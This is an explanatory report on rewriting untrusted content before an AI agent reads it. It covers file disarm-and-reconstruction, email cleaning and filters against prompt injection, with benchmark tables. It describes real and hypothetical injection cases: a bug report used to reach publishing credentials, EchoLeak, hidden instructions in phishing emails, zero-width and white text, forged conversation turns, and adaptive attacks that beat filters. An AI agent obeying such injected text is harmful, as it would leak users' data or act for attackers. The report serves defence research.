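# Gains and losses from rewriting untrusted content before an AI agent reads it

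## What does it mean to rewrite untrusted content, and why do it?

Rewriting untrusted content is a security practice in which a system changes incoming material before a person or program uses it, either by removing parts or by building a fresh copy. Untrusted content means files, messages, web pages or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator may have written. Examples include an email from a stranger and a customer review on a shop's website, even though the shop runs the page.

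Organisations have long treated email attachments and uploads this way. The most thorough version is called content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). Software takes a file apart, keeps only permitted elements and builds a new file from them, without deciding whether the original was malicious. Since 2025, researchers and developers have applied the idea to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading what they return and acting on it. A tool might search the web or open an inbox. The text or data it returns is called tool output, and much of it is untrusted content.

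### Pass it on, block it or alter it

The simplest way to handle untrusted content is to pass it on unchanged, which takes no extra work and loses no information. But this exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. (Some writers also use the term for a user who types hostile instructions directly, which is a different problem.) In December 2025 the maker of an AI coding tool set an agent to sort incoming bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that anyone able to file a bug report could inject instructions through it and from there reach the company's publishing credentials. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), an unknown party reportedly did so, and on 17 February 2026 published an unauthorised release that, for about eight hours, installed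 a program its users had not asked for.

Blocking needs a detector, which labels content safe or unsafe, stops what it labels unsafe, and leaves the rest unchanged. Antivirus software works like this. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) requires New Zealand's government agencies to block or quarantine anything that looks suspicious until a trusted party other than the sender has approved it. It is part of the information security manual from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency.

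A detector can miss an attack. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed that an incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without anyone clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past Microsoft's own detector for prompt injections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers attacked through it.

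A detector can also raise a false alarm, and then the reader loses a whole document over one odd line. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main obstacle in practice. Almost everything a working agent reads is harmless, so even a modest error rate keeps interrupting ordinary work, and developers decline to install the detector. The paper attributes the errors to the difficulty of judging whether an instruction is malicious, which depends on context. For example, a request to forward an invoice is routine in one inbox and theft in another.

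Altering means removing or replacing part of the content and passing on what remains. The component that does this is called a sanitizer for files and a filter for tool output. GCSB defines sanitisation as removing or altering active content (the parts of a file that can run, such as scripts) "while leaving the original content as intact as possible". It rates sanitisation as less secure than converting the file to another format, such as a slide deck to images, and recommends sanitisation where conversion would not be appropriate.

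One reason to rewrite untrusted content is that nobody has to decide which parts are malicious. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* recommends content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) because Office, PDF and image files can hide scripts and macros that anti-malware software does not always detect. A sanitizer that removes every script removes the malicious ones without having to identify them. Das and colleagues make the same argument for agents, reasoning that data should not contain any commands to an AI, so a filter can delete them all, including the malicious ones.

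An agent can also keep working after a filter removes text. If the filter wrongly deletes a sentence, the agent still has the rest of the page, whereas a detector that wrongly blocks the page leaves it with nothing. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress that a filter is also practical for developers because it sits in front of the model. It can therefore protect a commercial model whose internals the developer cannot access, and it does not require redesigning the whole system.

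The claim that rewriting needs no verdict is more accurate for files than for text, though. A text filter still has to decide whether a sentence is an instruction, and for whom, even if it may not have to decide whether the sentence is malicious.

### One email, two kinds of rewriting

Suppose Marta buys timber for a furniture workshop. A supplier emails her a spreadsheet of new prices, which contains a macro, a small program that can run when someone opens the document. In the email, the supplier thanks her for last month's order, gives two delivery dates, and asks her to confirm quantities by Thursday and to send the signed form to the warehouse this time. The email also contains, among these requests, a sentence instructing Marta's AI assistant to do something she has not asked for.

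The attachment is the easier half to sanitize, because a specification fixes where a spreadsheet file stores its cells, pictures and macros. A sanitizer uses that layout to find any macros, removes them and passes on the spreadsheet with the prices still in it. It doesn't check what a macro is for, so it would remove a supplier's bulk-discount calculator as well as a criminal's malware installer. If the macro was a discount calculator, Marta has lost something useful. This is called over-removal, which means deleting or changing harmless content that the reader needed.

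Sanitizing files still takes work. Many formats for seemingly static documents can contain active content, as GCSB points out, and files can contain other files, each of which needs the same treatment. But a format's specification states where active content may go. Software can even use an allow list, keeping only what the rules expressly permit and rejecting everything else. For example, if the rules permit only digits in a price field, no sentence can get through it.

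Nothing comparable exists for the body of the email. The sentence addressed to the assistant uses the same kind of words as the sentences around it, and Marta's deadline and change of address are instructions too. A crude filter that deleted every imperative sentence would remove the injection, but also the deadline and the change of address. Wang and colleagues raise this objection with an example from a standard test set, a harmless email consisting of a to-do list for the week.

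There are at least two ways to choose more precisely which instructions to remove. Das and colleagues trained a small model to mark only instructions that address an AI. In one of their training emails, which is much like Marta's, only the line aimed at the recipient's assistant is marked, not the requests to the recipient himself. Wang and colleagues instead give their filter the user's task along with the untrusted text, and train it to remove injections and any imperative sentences unrelated to the task. If Marta has asked her assistant to list everything the supplier needs from her, the Thursday deadline is part of the answer, and the filter can use her request to recognize that it should stay.

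Both rules leave hard cases. A request to update the supplier's bank details could be meant for Marta or for her assistant, and it could be honest or fraudulent. The wording might be identical in every case, so reading it carefully won't reveal who wrote it or why.

Prompt injection works because of how language models take in text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in SQL, a database language. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, Marta's request and the supplier's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens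 (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next, so that, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a demand in endless ways. A file sanitizer enforces a boundary that the file format already defines, whereas a text filter has to infer the boundary from meaning and will sometimes get it wrong.

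Marta's email is invented, but attackers have sent similar ones. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails that the security firm Barracuda analysed. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

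Both halves of that email complicate the division between files and text. Software cannot take apart an attachment it cannot open. GCSB advises blocking files that can't be inspected and raising an alert, so a system that prefers to alter content must still be able to block it. The hidden instructions were partly a format problem. The code that lays out an email also determines which text a person can see, so a program can strip much of the invisible text by rule, as it would strip a macro, and Barracuda recommends doing so. That rule would not remove the sentence in Marta's email, because it is visible.

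### Measuring a defence

Researchers judge these defences mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, or its score on them, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. It is easy to perfect either number while ignoring the other. For example, a filter that deleted the full text of every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the assistant could not do any task that requires reading that text.

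Das and colleagues found a detector that came close to doing this. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a test environment with 97 tasks such as managing an inbox, using an e-banking site and booking travel. The filter in the table is the version they trained partly on examples of attacks.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
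| None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| Detector | 7.22% | 7.80% | 0.00% |
| Filter | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |

The detector has a perfect security score, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed without an attacker from 67 to 7. The filter let a few attacks through, but the agent completed 75 tasks in the same attack-free conditions. The increase from 67 to 75 is probably due more to noise than to any benefit from deleting text, since the same filter reduced the number of completed tasks by four with a Claude model and by five with a Gemini model.

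The attack behind these figures was fixed, meaning that it was written in advance and did not change in response to the defence. Real attackers can try again, and in an adaptive attack they revise their attempts based on how a particular defence behaves. A defence can look excellent against a fixed attack but nearly useless against an adaptive one.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called PISanitizer on 13 sets of tasks, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. The filter cut the average success rate of a fixed attack from 72% to 4%. But when a second language model reworded the injected text based on the defence's reactions, the success rate rose to 86% with the filter still in place. Utility without an attack was 74% with or without the filter, so neither utility nor the fixed attack revealed this weakness. The tests used a small open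 model, and the exact percentages may not carry over to stronger ones.

Attention-Tracker, a detector, was the only one of the eight defences Geng and colleagues tested that held the adaptive attack's success rate to about 1%. It also reduced average utility without an attack from 74% to 15%.

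## How are files and email stripped and rebuilt?

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) products apply the kind of rule that removed the macro from Marta's spreadsheet to every part of a file. Glasswall, a British vendor, describes the process in four stages, and its American competitor OPSWAT describes it in five. In full, it has six steps. The sanitizer identifies the file's real type, takes the file apart, compares each part with a policy, removes or replaces what the policy forbids, writes a new file, and checks the result.

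Suppose Marta's timber supplier also attaches an order form in Word. It contains the company logo, a macro that adds up the total, an embedded spreadsheet of timber grades, a link to the terms of sale, and the author's name.

### From the old file to the new one

The sanitizer can't rely on a file's name to identify its type, because anyone can change the extension. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024), which covers a Texas laboratory's test of an OPSWAT product, calls for identifying files by their content, including "magic bytes", a short sequence that marks the start of many formats. SecureIQLab shows in a separate demonstration that a modern Word file starts with the letters PK, the mark of a ZIP archive. Excel files and ordinary ZIPs start the same way, so the sanitizer has to look further into the file to tell them apart.

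A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. One program may display it as a picture while another runs it as a script. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, found 30 polyglots that attackers had used and 15 attacks that relied on one. They also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 files that were both a JPEG picture and a malicious Java program. They suspect that the products recognised the picture and never examined the program. A sanitizer that gets the type wrong at this stage will take the file apart as the wrong format.

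The sanitizer then takes the file apart. A Word document is a ZIP of smaller files, with text and layout in XML, a markup language, alongside pictures and embedded objects. *REPDF* (2026), a paper on repairing damaged PDFs, lists four parts of a PDF: a header giving the version, a body of numbered objects such as pages, fonts and images, a cross-reference table recording where each object starts, and a trailer. A script in a PDF is also an object in the body. If the sanitizer finds a file inside the file, such as Marta's spreadsheet of timber grades, it goes back to the first step for that file.

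The sanitizer then checks its findings against a policy that the organisation can adjust. On Fortinet's email gateway, for example, administrators choose which kinds of Office metadata, such as comments, to remove. SecureIQLab describes a setting that keeps digitally signed macros. Two companies using the same product can therefore get different versions of the same order form.

After that, the sanitizer can either delete the forbidden parts of the original or write a new file. Writing a new file is safer because the sanitizer copies only what it has parsed. ImSan, an image tool built by Koch and colleagues, does this with little code. It opens a picture with Pillow, a widely used image library, and saves it to a new file without its metadata. The new file leaves out anything an attacker attached before or after the image or put in a comment field, because none of that is part of the picture.

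The last step is to check the sanitized file. OPSWAT tests its own product by turning each page of the original and sanitized files into an image and scoring how alike they look. This would catch a missing logo or a table that has moved, but not the missing macro, because the order form looks the same without it.

The sanitizer has to open a dangerous file to take it apart, which is itself risky. Everfox, another vendor, warns that the checking software may have a flaw in how it handles invalid PDF data. Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in an isolated environment because Pillow had two reported vulnerabilities in 2022.

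### What happens to each part of the order form

| Part | Usual treatment | What changes for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Macro that adds up the total | Remove it, unless the policy permits signed macros | She adds up the total herself |
| Embedded spreadsheet | Remove it, or sanitize it as a separate file | She may be unable to open it |
| Link to the terms of sale | Keep, disable or replace it | She may have to ask for the address |
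| Logo | Decode the picture and encode it again | It may look slightly worse |
| Author's name and comments | Remove them if the policy requires it | She can't see who wrote the form |

A PDF gets much the same treatment, except that the code in it is scripts rather than macros. A PDF may also contain a fillable form, and OPSWAT's *Deep CDR™ Technology Support for PDF Files* lists forms among the parts that the company's product processes.

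Embedded objects have a history of security flaws. Microsoft's Object Linking and Embedding (OLE) lets a document in one program contain an object that belongs to another, so opening a Word file can run other software. *Be Careful of What You Embed* (2024) reports 26 confirmed vulnerabilities in OLE across several versions of Windows. Seventeen received official vulnerability numbers, and all 17 could let an attacker run code remotely.

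Other attacks use parts that every policy permits, such as a font or picture that can trigger a bug in the program that displays it. Ran Dubin addresses this in *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) by automatically converting detection rules, which describe known attacks, into removal rules. OPSWAT seems to do something similar, as its *Deep CDR™ Technology Support for MS Office Files* pairs a feature named "Remove Suspicious Node" with one vulnerability from 2025.

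The usual claim that CDR does not depend on detection holds well for macros and scripts, which a sanitizer can remove entirely, but less well for attacks that exploit bugs in the program that opens the file. Rebuilding the file may happen to disarm an unknown attack of this kind, but nobody can write a rule to remove it until someone has discovered it.

### Flattening, stripping and full reconstruction

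*A Complete Guide to Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*, from another vendor, Votiro, divides products into three types by how much of the original they keep.

Type 1 flattens the file into a PDF or, in some products, an image. Marta could read and print a flattened order form but could not type in it, and Votiro calls the result "safe but unfunctional". The New Zealand guidance described earlier rates conversion as more secure than sanitisation, but conversion can drop content that a buyer would expect it to keep. According to *Supported File Types*, a section of OPSWAT's product manual, converting an Excel workbook to text keeps only the first sheet. If the supplier listed oak prices on the first sheet and pine prices on the second, Marta would get only the oak prices.

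Type 2 strips active content and keeps the file format, so the order form is still a Word document that Marta can fill in. But most of its structure still comes from the sender, so anything dangerous that the sanitizer does not recognise as active content may stay in the file.

Type 3, full reconstruction, extracts the permitted content and writes it into a new file that follows the format's specification. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes an elaborate version for moving documents into protected networks. Software converts the document into a simplified text description and its pictures into plain bitmaps. A hardware device checks the description and sends it to the protected network, where software builds a new document from it, so the original file never enters the network.

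Votiro describes Type 3 as cleaning a file without affecting its usability. Avigdor, a vice president at Votiro, writes in *Insights from CISA's Study on CDR* that the more advanced products keep macros as well as formatting and layout. Marta would then get her total added up. But a product that keeps useful macros and removes harmful ones has to tell them apart, which is the decision CDR was meant to avoid. A product that keeps only signed macros avoids that decision but relies on the signer being trustworthy.

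### Government guidance on importing files

Glasswall attributes its hardware check to a recommendation from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published a pattern for safely importing data. The pattern is to convert a complicated file into a simple format and then verify the simple version, because a program can fully check a plain description but can't fully check a Word document. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a sales brochure built around the pattern, also argues that antivirus software needs regular updates, and that on a network cut off from the internet, the channel that brings them in is itself a security risk.

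The NCSC is now retiring the import pattern. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) sets out new guidance on moving data between systems with different levels of trust. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Cyber security* (2026), counts six new design principles, which replace the earlier ones for new systems. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns for importing and exporting data will gradually replace the old ones. A vendor that still advertises compliance with the import pattern is therefore citing guidance that is being replaced.

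In its new guidance, the NCSC also asks organisations to work out which data needs to move between networks and what threatens it along the way. It rejects the view of cross-domain security as a single appliance placed between two networks "with the intention of eliminating risk".

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires organisations to hold users accountable for the data transfers they perform. *ISM-1778*, a control in Australia's information security manual, is similar to New Zealand's rule and requires manually imported data that fails a security check to stay in quarantine until someone has reviewed it.

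### Cleaning an email

Many of these files arrive by email. The security firm Barracuda examined 300,000 malicious files over the year to April 2019 and found that 48% were documents, according to Brady's *Eliminating the Embedded Malware Threat at the Binary Level* (2022).

A gateway can also clean the message itself. Most business email uses HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain scripts, forms and instructions to load material from elsewhere. An HTML cleaner keeps only what is on an allow list, which includes paragraphs, tables and bold type but not scripts. A stricter gateway converts the whole message to plain text. These rules suit email because emails rarely need scripts to be readable. Many web pages do need them, and OPSWAT warns customers not to use its HTML cleaning on ordinary web traffic.

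An HTML cleaner that removes only active content protects the program that displays the message. It leaves white text on a white background in place because that text is harmless to a browser, but an AI assistant can still read it.

The gateway holds the message, runs each attachment through CDR or converts it to another format, and replaces the original with the result. Some gateways also open the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where software monitors what the file does. Fortinet's gateway skips the sandbox scan by default if CDR has disarmed the attachment, although administrators can turn the scan back on. Skipping the scan saves time but removes the second check, so anything harmful that CDR misses reaches the inbox.

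Links need different treatment because the danger is in the page they open. A link to a fake login page can have the same form, in both wording and code, as a link to the terms of sale. A gateway can disable every link, leaving the address as text, or rewrite the links.

In link rewriting, the gateway replaces each address with one that points to the security company's server and contains the original address. When Marta clicks on the terms of sale, her browser goes to that server first. The server recovers the original address, checks it against current information about dangerous sites, and either sends her on or shows a warning. Checking at the time of the click is useful because an attacker can link to a harmless page, wait until the email has passed the gateway, and then put something malicious on the page.

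Link rewriting, unlike macro removal, relies on a detector. It changes every link in the message so that the detector can check the destination later. If the site is unknown to the detector, Marta still reaches it. Rewriting also hides the supplier's real web address, so it is harder for her to judge the link herself.

### What the tests measured

The academic results are good but more modest than the advertising. Dubin (2023), in *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of PDF Files*, built a PDF sanitizer and tested it on well-known PDF collections. It disarmed and rebuilt 90% of the malicious files and quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had abnormal structures. Quarantine kept the attacks in those files from reaching readers but also withheld the documents, so in these cases the sanitizer simply blocked files, as a detector would. Dubin also measured how closely the rebuilt files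 resembled the originals and found them usable.

Dubin tested two other formats. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) reports that his system disarmed the malicious parts of Rich Text Format documents and left the files working. For the older Office formats based on OLE, he reports disarming "most of the threats". In all three studies he tested a system he had designed. He also stresses that each format needs its own sanitizer, so a good result on PDFs is no evidence that a sanitizer for Excel files will work.

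Koch and colleagues tested ImSan on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots, and it disarmed all of them. They kept the sample small so that they could inspect the code of each rebuilt image by hand instead of relying on a detector. They also tried detecting image polyglots with hand-written pattern rules, which found only 82%.

This is about the cleanest comparison available between rebuilding and rule-based detection, and rebuilding did much better. But images are an easy case, because people need little from an image file except the picture, while an order form has many parts they need. The team's own generator made the polyglots by combining harmless files in ways that copied real attacks. Even with 392 successes and no failures, the true failure rate on files of the same kind could be as high as about 0.8%. Koch and colleagues left testing commercial CDR products for later work.

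Vendors most often cite a 98% reduction in risky content, a figure from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Sasa Software's *New study from CISA*, for instance, puts it in the headline. The figure comes from a conference talk in San Francisco on 26 April 2023, for which CISA lists Olga Livingston and Thomas Ruoff as the speakers.

TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023) describes two pilots on email attachments. CISA ran the first in 2019 with the Department of Homeland Security and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. It covered more than 28,000 files and reduced risky content by 93%. The second, in 2021, used the email of university students and employees and produced the 98% figure. Before cleaning, 6% of the students' files and 7.9% of the employees' files showed signs of risk, so most of the attachments had nothing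 for CDR to remove.

The 98% is the combined result of three products, made by Glasswall, OPSWAT and PuriFile, which CISA's platform ran on each file in turn. Ruoff said such products are highly effective alone but "really, really effective" one after another. Avigdor, whose company was not in the chain, objects that a single mature product should have been enough, and compares the arrangement to washing the same laundry twice. But if the later products do remove more, as Ruoff reported, the first must have missed something.

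The 98% also depends on how CISA measured risk. According to Avigdor, it comes from static analysis, in which software examines a file without running it. CISA also used dynamic analysis, which opens the file in a sandbox, and by that measure the reduction was between 52% and 74%, depending on the file type. The quarter to half of flagged risk that remained after three sanitizers may include false alarms, since a sandbox can flag harmless behaviour, and active content that the sanitizers missed. The published accounts do not establish how much of it was either.

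Both measurements are also limited because CISA used detectors to count the risky content before and after CDR. The counts would have missed any attack those tools could not detect, yet vendors recommend CDR above all for attacks that no detector recognises.

Commercial laboratories report perfect scores for OPSWAT's product. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes an October 2023 test in which testers hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives. OPSWAT (2024) announced the result as 100% for both protection and accuracy. SecureIQLab also gave the product 100%, on every file type and attack the test applied to. OPSWAT (2026) announced a third perfect score in September, from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives. That test used more than 300 cases in about 50 formats, while the product supports over 200 formats.

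SecureIQLab's report is hard to evaluate because it does not give the number of files tested or name the funder. OPSWAT's announcement of the AV-Comparatives result does not name a funder either. SecureIQLab also writes that a failure "can only be determined within the context of policy", so a macro that the policy permits would not count against the product. The report gives a usability score of 100% for ZIP bombs, which are small archives built to expand to an enormous size, without explaining what usability means for such files.

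Vendors promise more than even a perfect score in a careful test would support. OPSWAT claims in its manual that CDR "prevents any possibility" of malicious content executing. In the same manual, it lists 28 file types, including OneNote notebooks, for which sanitization is still in beta, and advises customers to treat one old Korean document format as suspicious because the product can't sanitize it. Glasswall promises that "only safe, clean and fully functioning files" will enter an organisation. Both companies' products were in CISA's chain of three in 2021, when the sandbox was still flagging at least a quarter of the risky content at the end.

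## How do filters delete suspect text from tool outputs?

Filters built for agents often start by deleting text that a person looking at the page could not see, such as white words on a white background, which email cleaners leave in place. They pass on the remaining words unchanged.

### Text that people cannot see

Several methods hide text from people but not from a model. A web page's code can mark a passage as hidden or place it off-screen. The text can also sit in alt text, which describes a picture for people who can't see it, or in ARIA labels, which describe buttons and menus to screen-reading software. Unicode, the standard catalogue of written characters, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

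Filters need different rules for different kinds of suspect text. An HTML cleaner parses the page and removes hidden passages and risky attributes. Unicode normalisation works on individual characters, deleting invisible ones and replacing some lookalikes with their ordinary forms.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much each method helps. They built 6,200 pages styled like social media posts and tested systems that look up pages relevant to a question and have a language model answer from them. These systems are simpler than agents because they call no tools. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the injected instruction in its answer. The models were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 from April 2024, and Qwen2.5 14B from September 2024.

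| Where the attacker put the text | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

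Each method works against the kind of attack it was designed for and does almost nothing against others. HTML cleaning cut attacks through hidden passages by about two thirds but had no real effect on those using zero-width characters, while normalisation reduced zero-width attacks but had no real effect on hidden passages. Neither did much about attacks through ARIA labels, perhaps because removing the labels would make pages unusable for blind readers.

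The last column overstates the effect of cleaning because it includes a third defence, which makes the model cite a passage for every sentence of its answer and try again if it doesn't. Guo and Wei give no attack success rate for the two cleaning methods together. Taking the lower of their separate rates in each row gives an average of about 10%, so the further drop to 4.7% probably comes from the citation rule.

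Almost half of the attacks that still worked used commands in the visible body of the page, which rules about hidden text cannot catch. But cleaning had little effect on performance. HTML cleaning added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

### Cleaning in standards and products

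Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server to "sanitize tool outputs" and recommends that the agent's software validate results before the model reads them. It doesn't explain how to sanitize an output or what a clean one would look like. The security company Arcjet also remarks on how much the word "sanitize" has to cover, in *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*.

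OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, gives more specific advice. Its *MCP06:2025* advises developers to strip document metadata and remove invisible characters, control sequences and comments. They should also scan for phrases that resemble instructions, such as "delete", "export" and "send to", and block or redact what they find. Marta, the timber buyer, would lose very little from the first step, but the second could remove her supplier's request to send the signed form to the warehouse. The second step also relies on the kind of phrase list that David C warned attackers can evade by rewording. OWASP still describes the list containing this advice as a beta release.

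GitHub (2025) turned on filtering by default in its MCP server in December 2025. Before an agent reads a bug report or proposed code change, the server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and hidden text attached to code blocks, but keeps the code itself.

Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes a similar filter for a network security product. Administrators can write free text in fields such as rule descriptions, and an agent may later read this text. The filter removes invisible characters and all HTML tags. It replaces each image with its description, so the image's web address never reaches the agent, and makes each link's address visible.

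Zscaler's filter also deals with forged conversation markers. A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of text, in which markers show where the turns of the system, the user and the model begin. An attacker can imitate those markers so that part of a web page looks like a new message from the user. If the label on a block of code contains a word such as "system" or "user", the filter changes the label to "text" and leaves the block's contents unchanged.

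Zscaler acknowledges that its filter lets through rule descriptions that openly tell the agent to disregard its instructions, and calls this a problem for the model to handle. The filter has 46 software tests, which check that particular inputs produce the intended output. Neither Zscaler nor GitHub gives an attack success rate for its filter.

GitHub offers a stricter option called Lockdown mode, which filters text by author, regardless of wording. In public projects, it withholds text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the project's code. This would block both visible and hidden injections from strangers, but it would also have withheld most of the public bug reports that an agent like Cline's was meant to sort.

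Arcjet mostly avoids deletion. Its server writes a short summary using only values it controls, such as fixed phrases and counts, and puts anything an outsider might have written in a separate field labelled as untrusted. The agent can still read the evidence and see which words came from outside. Arcjet concedes that labelling does not make the model safe, since the model may follow the untrusted text anyway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that scans each tool's response for injections, after which the operator's policy determines whether to block the response, sanitize it or only log the finding.

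### Deleting text and checking where an action goes

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) extends fixed rules to visible text and adds a separate check on the agent's actions. Its filter, which needs no language model, deletes forged conversation turns together with their contents. It replaces some other passages with a neutral placeholder, including any that address the agent about its task, dictate a tool call, or claim that a payee's bank account has changed.

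The rule about bank accounts removes a claim that a supplier has new bank details, whether the claim is honest or fraudulent. No ordinary text in AgentDojo, the test environment, matches the rule, so the utility figures don't show how much it would harm a business whose supplier really has changed banks.

The check runs later, when the agent tries to send something or pay someone. Tools usually return an email as separate fields for the sender, subject and body. If Marta asks her assistant to answer the supplier, the address comes from the sender field and the check allows the reply. If a sentence in the body tells the assistant to copy in someone else, that address appears only in free text, and the check blocks it. Rewording the sentence makes no difference, because the check depends only on where the address came from.

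This check is strict enough to block legitimate actions. If Marta asked her assistant to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes, the check would block the action unless one of a few fixed exceptions applied. A second language model, Gemma 4 31B, therefore reviews some blocked actions and can restore one if both the recipient and the content fit what the user asked for.

SPILLWAY keeps the filter's deleted passages as evidence and never queries the reviewing model about a recipient or account that appears in one of them.

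Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3 8B, a small open model from April 2025, with 949 attacked cases per arrangement. The check alone kept all attackers from receiving data or money. When they added only the reviewing model, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the filter, the text containing that account was deleted, so the reviewing model was never asked about the transfer.

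In these tests, the check protected against sending things to the wrong place, and the filter kept the reviewing model from undoing that protection. Adding the filter to the check also raised utility under attack, from about 18% to 29% on tasks in a workplace chat program and from 24% to 34% on travel tasks. Without the filter, an agent that reads an injection may keep attempting the attacker's task, even if every attempt fails, instead of getting on with the user's task. The chat result was still well below the 42% that the agent achieved with no defence.

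It is unclear how many attacks the filter would stop alone, because Lim and colleagues did not test it without the check. They also used the standard attack in AgentDojo, which was easy for the filter to catch because one of its rules matches that attack's exact template.

The wider test covered three models: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3-Coder 30B from July 2025 and GPT-4o mini from July 2024. SPILLWAY reduced the average attack success rate from 30.5% to zero. Average utility under attack rose from 41.7% to 47.4%, but utility without an attack fell from 54.0% to 52.2%.

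The stress tests used attacks that the filter's template rule was not written for:

| Attack | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SPILLWAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged conversation turns, office tasks | Qwen3 8B | 24.5% | 0% |
| Forged conversation turns, chat tasks | Qwen3 8B | 64.8% | 0% |
| Attacks optimised against another defence | GPT-4o mini | 32.9% to 57.1% | 0% |
| Attacks from a model trained to write them | GPT-4o mini | 56.8% | 0.6% |

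Deleting the forged turns raised utility from 5% to 42% on office tasks and from 10% to 33% on chat tasks. The zero in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because Lim and colleagues had used four of the 389 cases while writing their rules. In two sets of 144 banking cases that they had not used, the attacks succeeded in 1.4% of cases in one set and in none in the other.

The last row is the most informative about what the filter and the check each contribute. With SPILLWAY, GPT-4o mini completed about 61% of tasks under the standard attack but only 26% when the attacks came from the trained model. Most likely, the filter's fixed rules missed much of the unfamiliar wording, and the agent then read it and lost track of the user's task, while the check kept refusing the attacker's destinations. All of these attacks were fixed text, written earlier and replayed by Lim and colleagues.

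In another test, the attacker sent the email, so the attacker's address appeared in the trusted sender field. This test proves little about how well the system stops attacks, since the undefended agent fell for only one of the 126. But deletion may have made the agent less useful, as it completed 61.1% of tasks with the check alone and 54.8% with the full system.

The check also cannot stop an injection that makes the agent send false information to the right person, or one that inserts a recommendation into the agent's answer. SPILLWAY has additional rules for some of these cases, but its guarantee covers only where an action goes.

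### Labelling instructions word by word

A fixed rule works only if its writer anticipated the attacker's wording. CommandSans, which Das and colleagues published in October 2025, instead uses a classifier trained on examples to label each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not. The filter then deletes the tokens labeled as instructions. The classifier has 279 million parameters, which is very small by the standards of language models.

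Das and colleagues deliberately chose a small model that can label text but has not learned to carry out requests. A large language model asked to find instructions might follow one of them, so it would also need protection.

The basic version's training data contained no attacks. Das and colleagues took 2,000 examples from each of two public collections, one about calling tools and one about following instructions, and had GPT-4 mark every instruction aimed at an AI. They manually checked 100 examples at a time and found wrong labels in fewer than 5% on average. For the augmented version, they added 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing injections. They also added random characters and HTML tags to make the classifier harder to confuse.

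They tested both on GPT-4o from May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. They again used AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Model | Filter | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.07% | 46.89% | 34.67% |
| | Basic | 74.23% | 63.01% | 5.80% |
| | Augmented | 77.32% | 63.75% | 3.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 88.66% | 82.09% | 4.95% |
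| | Basic | 84.54% | 81.98% | 1.16% |
| | Augmented | 84.54% | 79.03% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.38% | 64.59% | 16.02% |
| | Basic | 68.04% | 63.12% | 2.53% |
| | Augmented | 74.23% | 59.01% | 0.84% |

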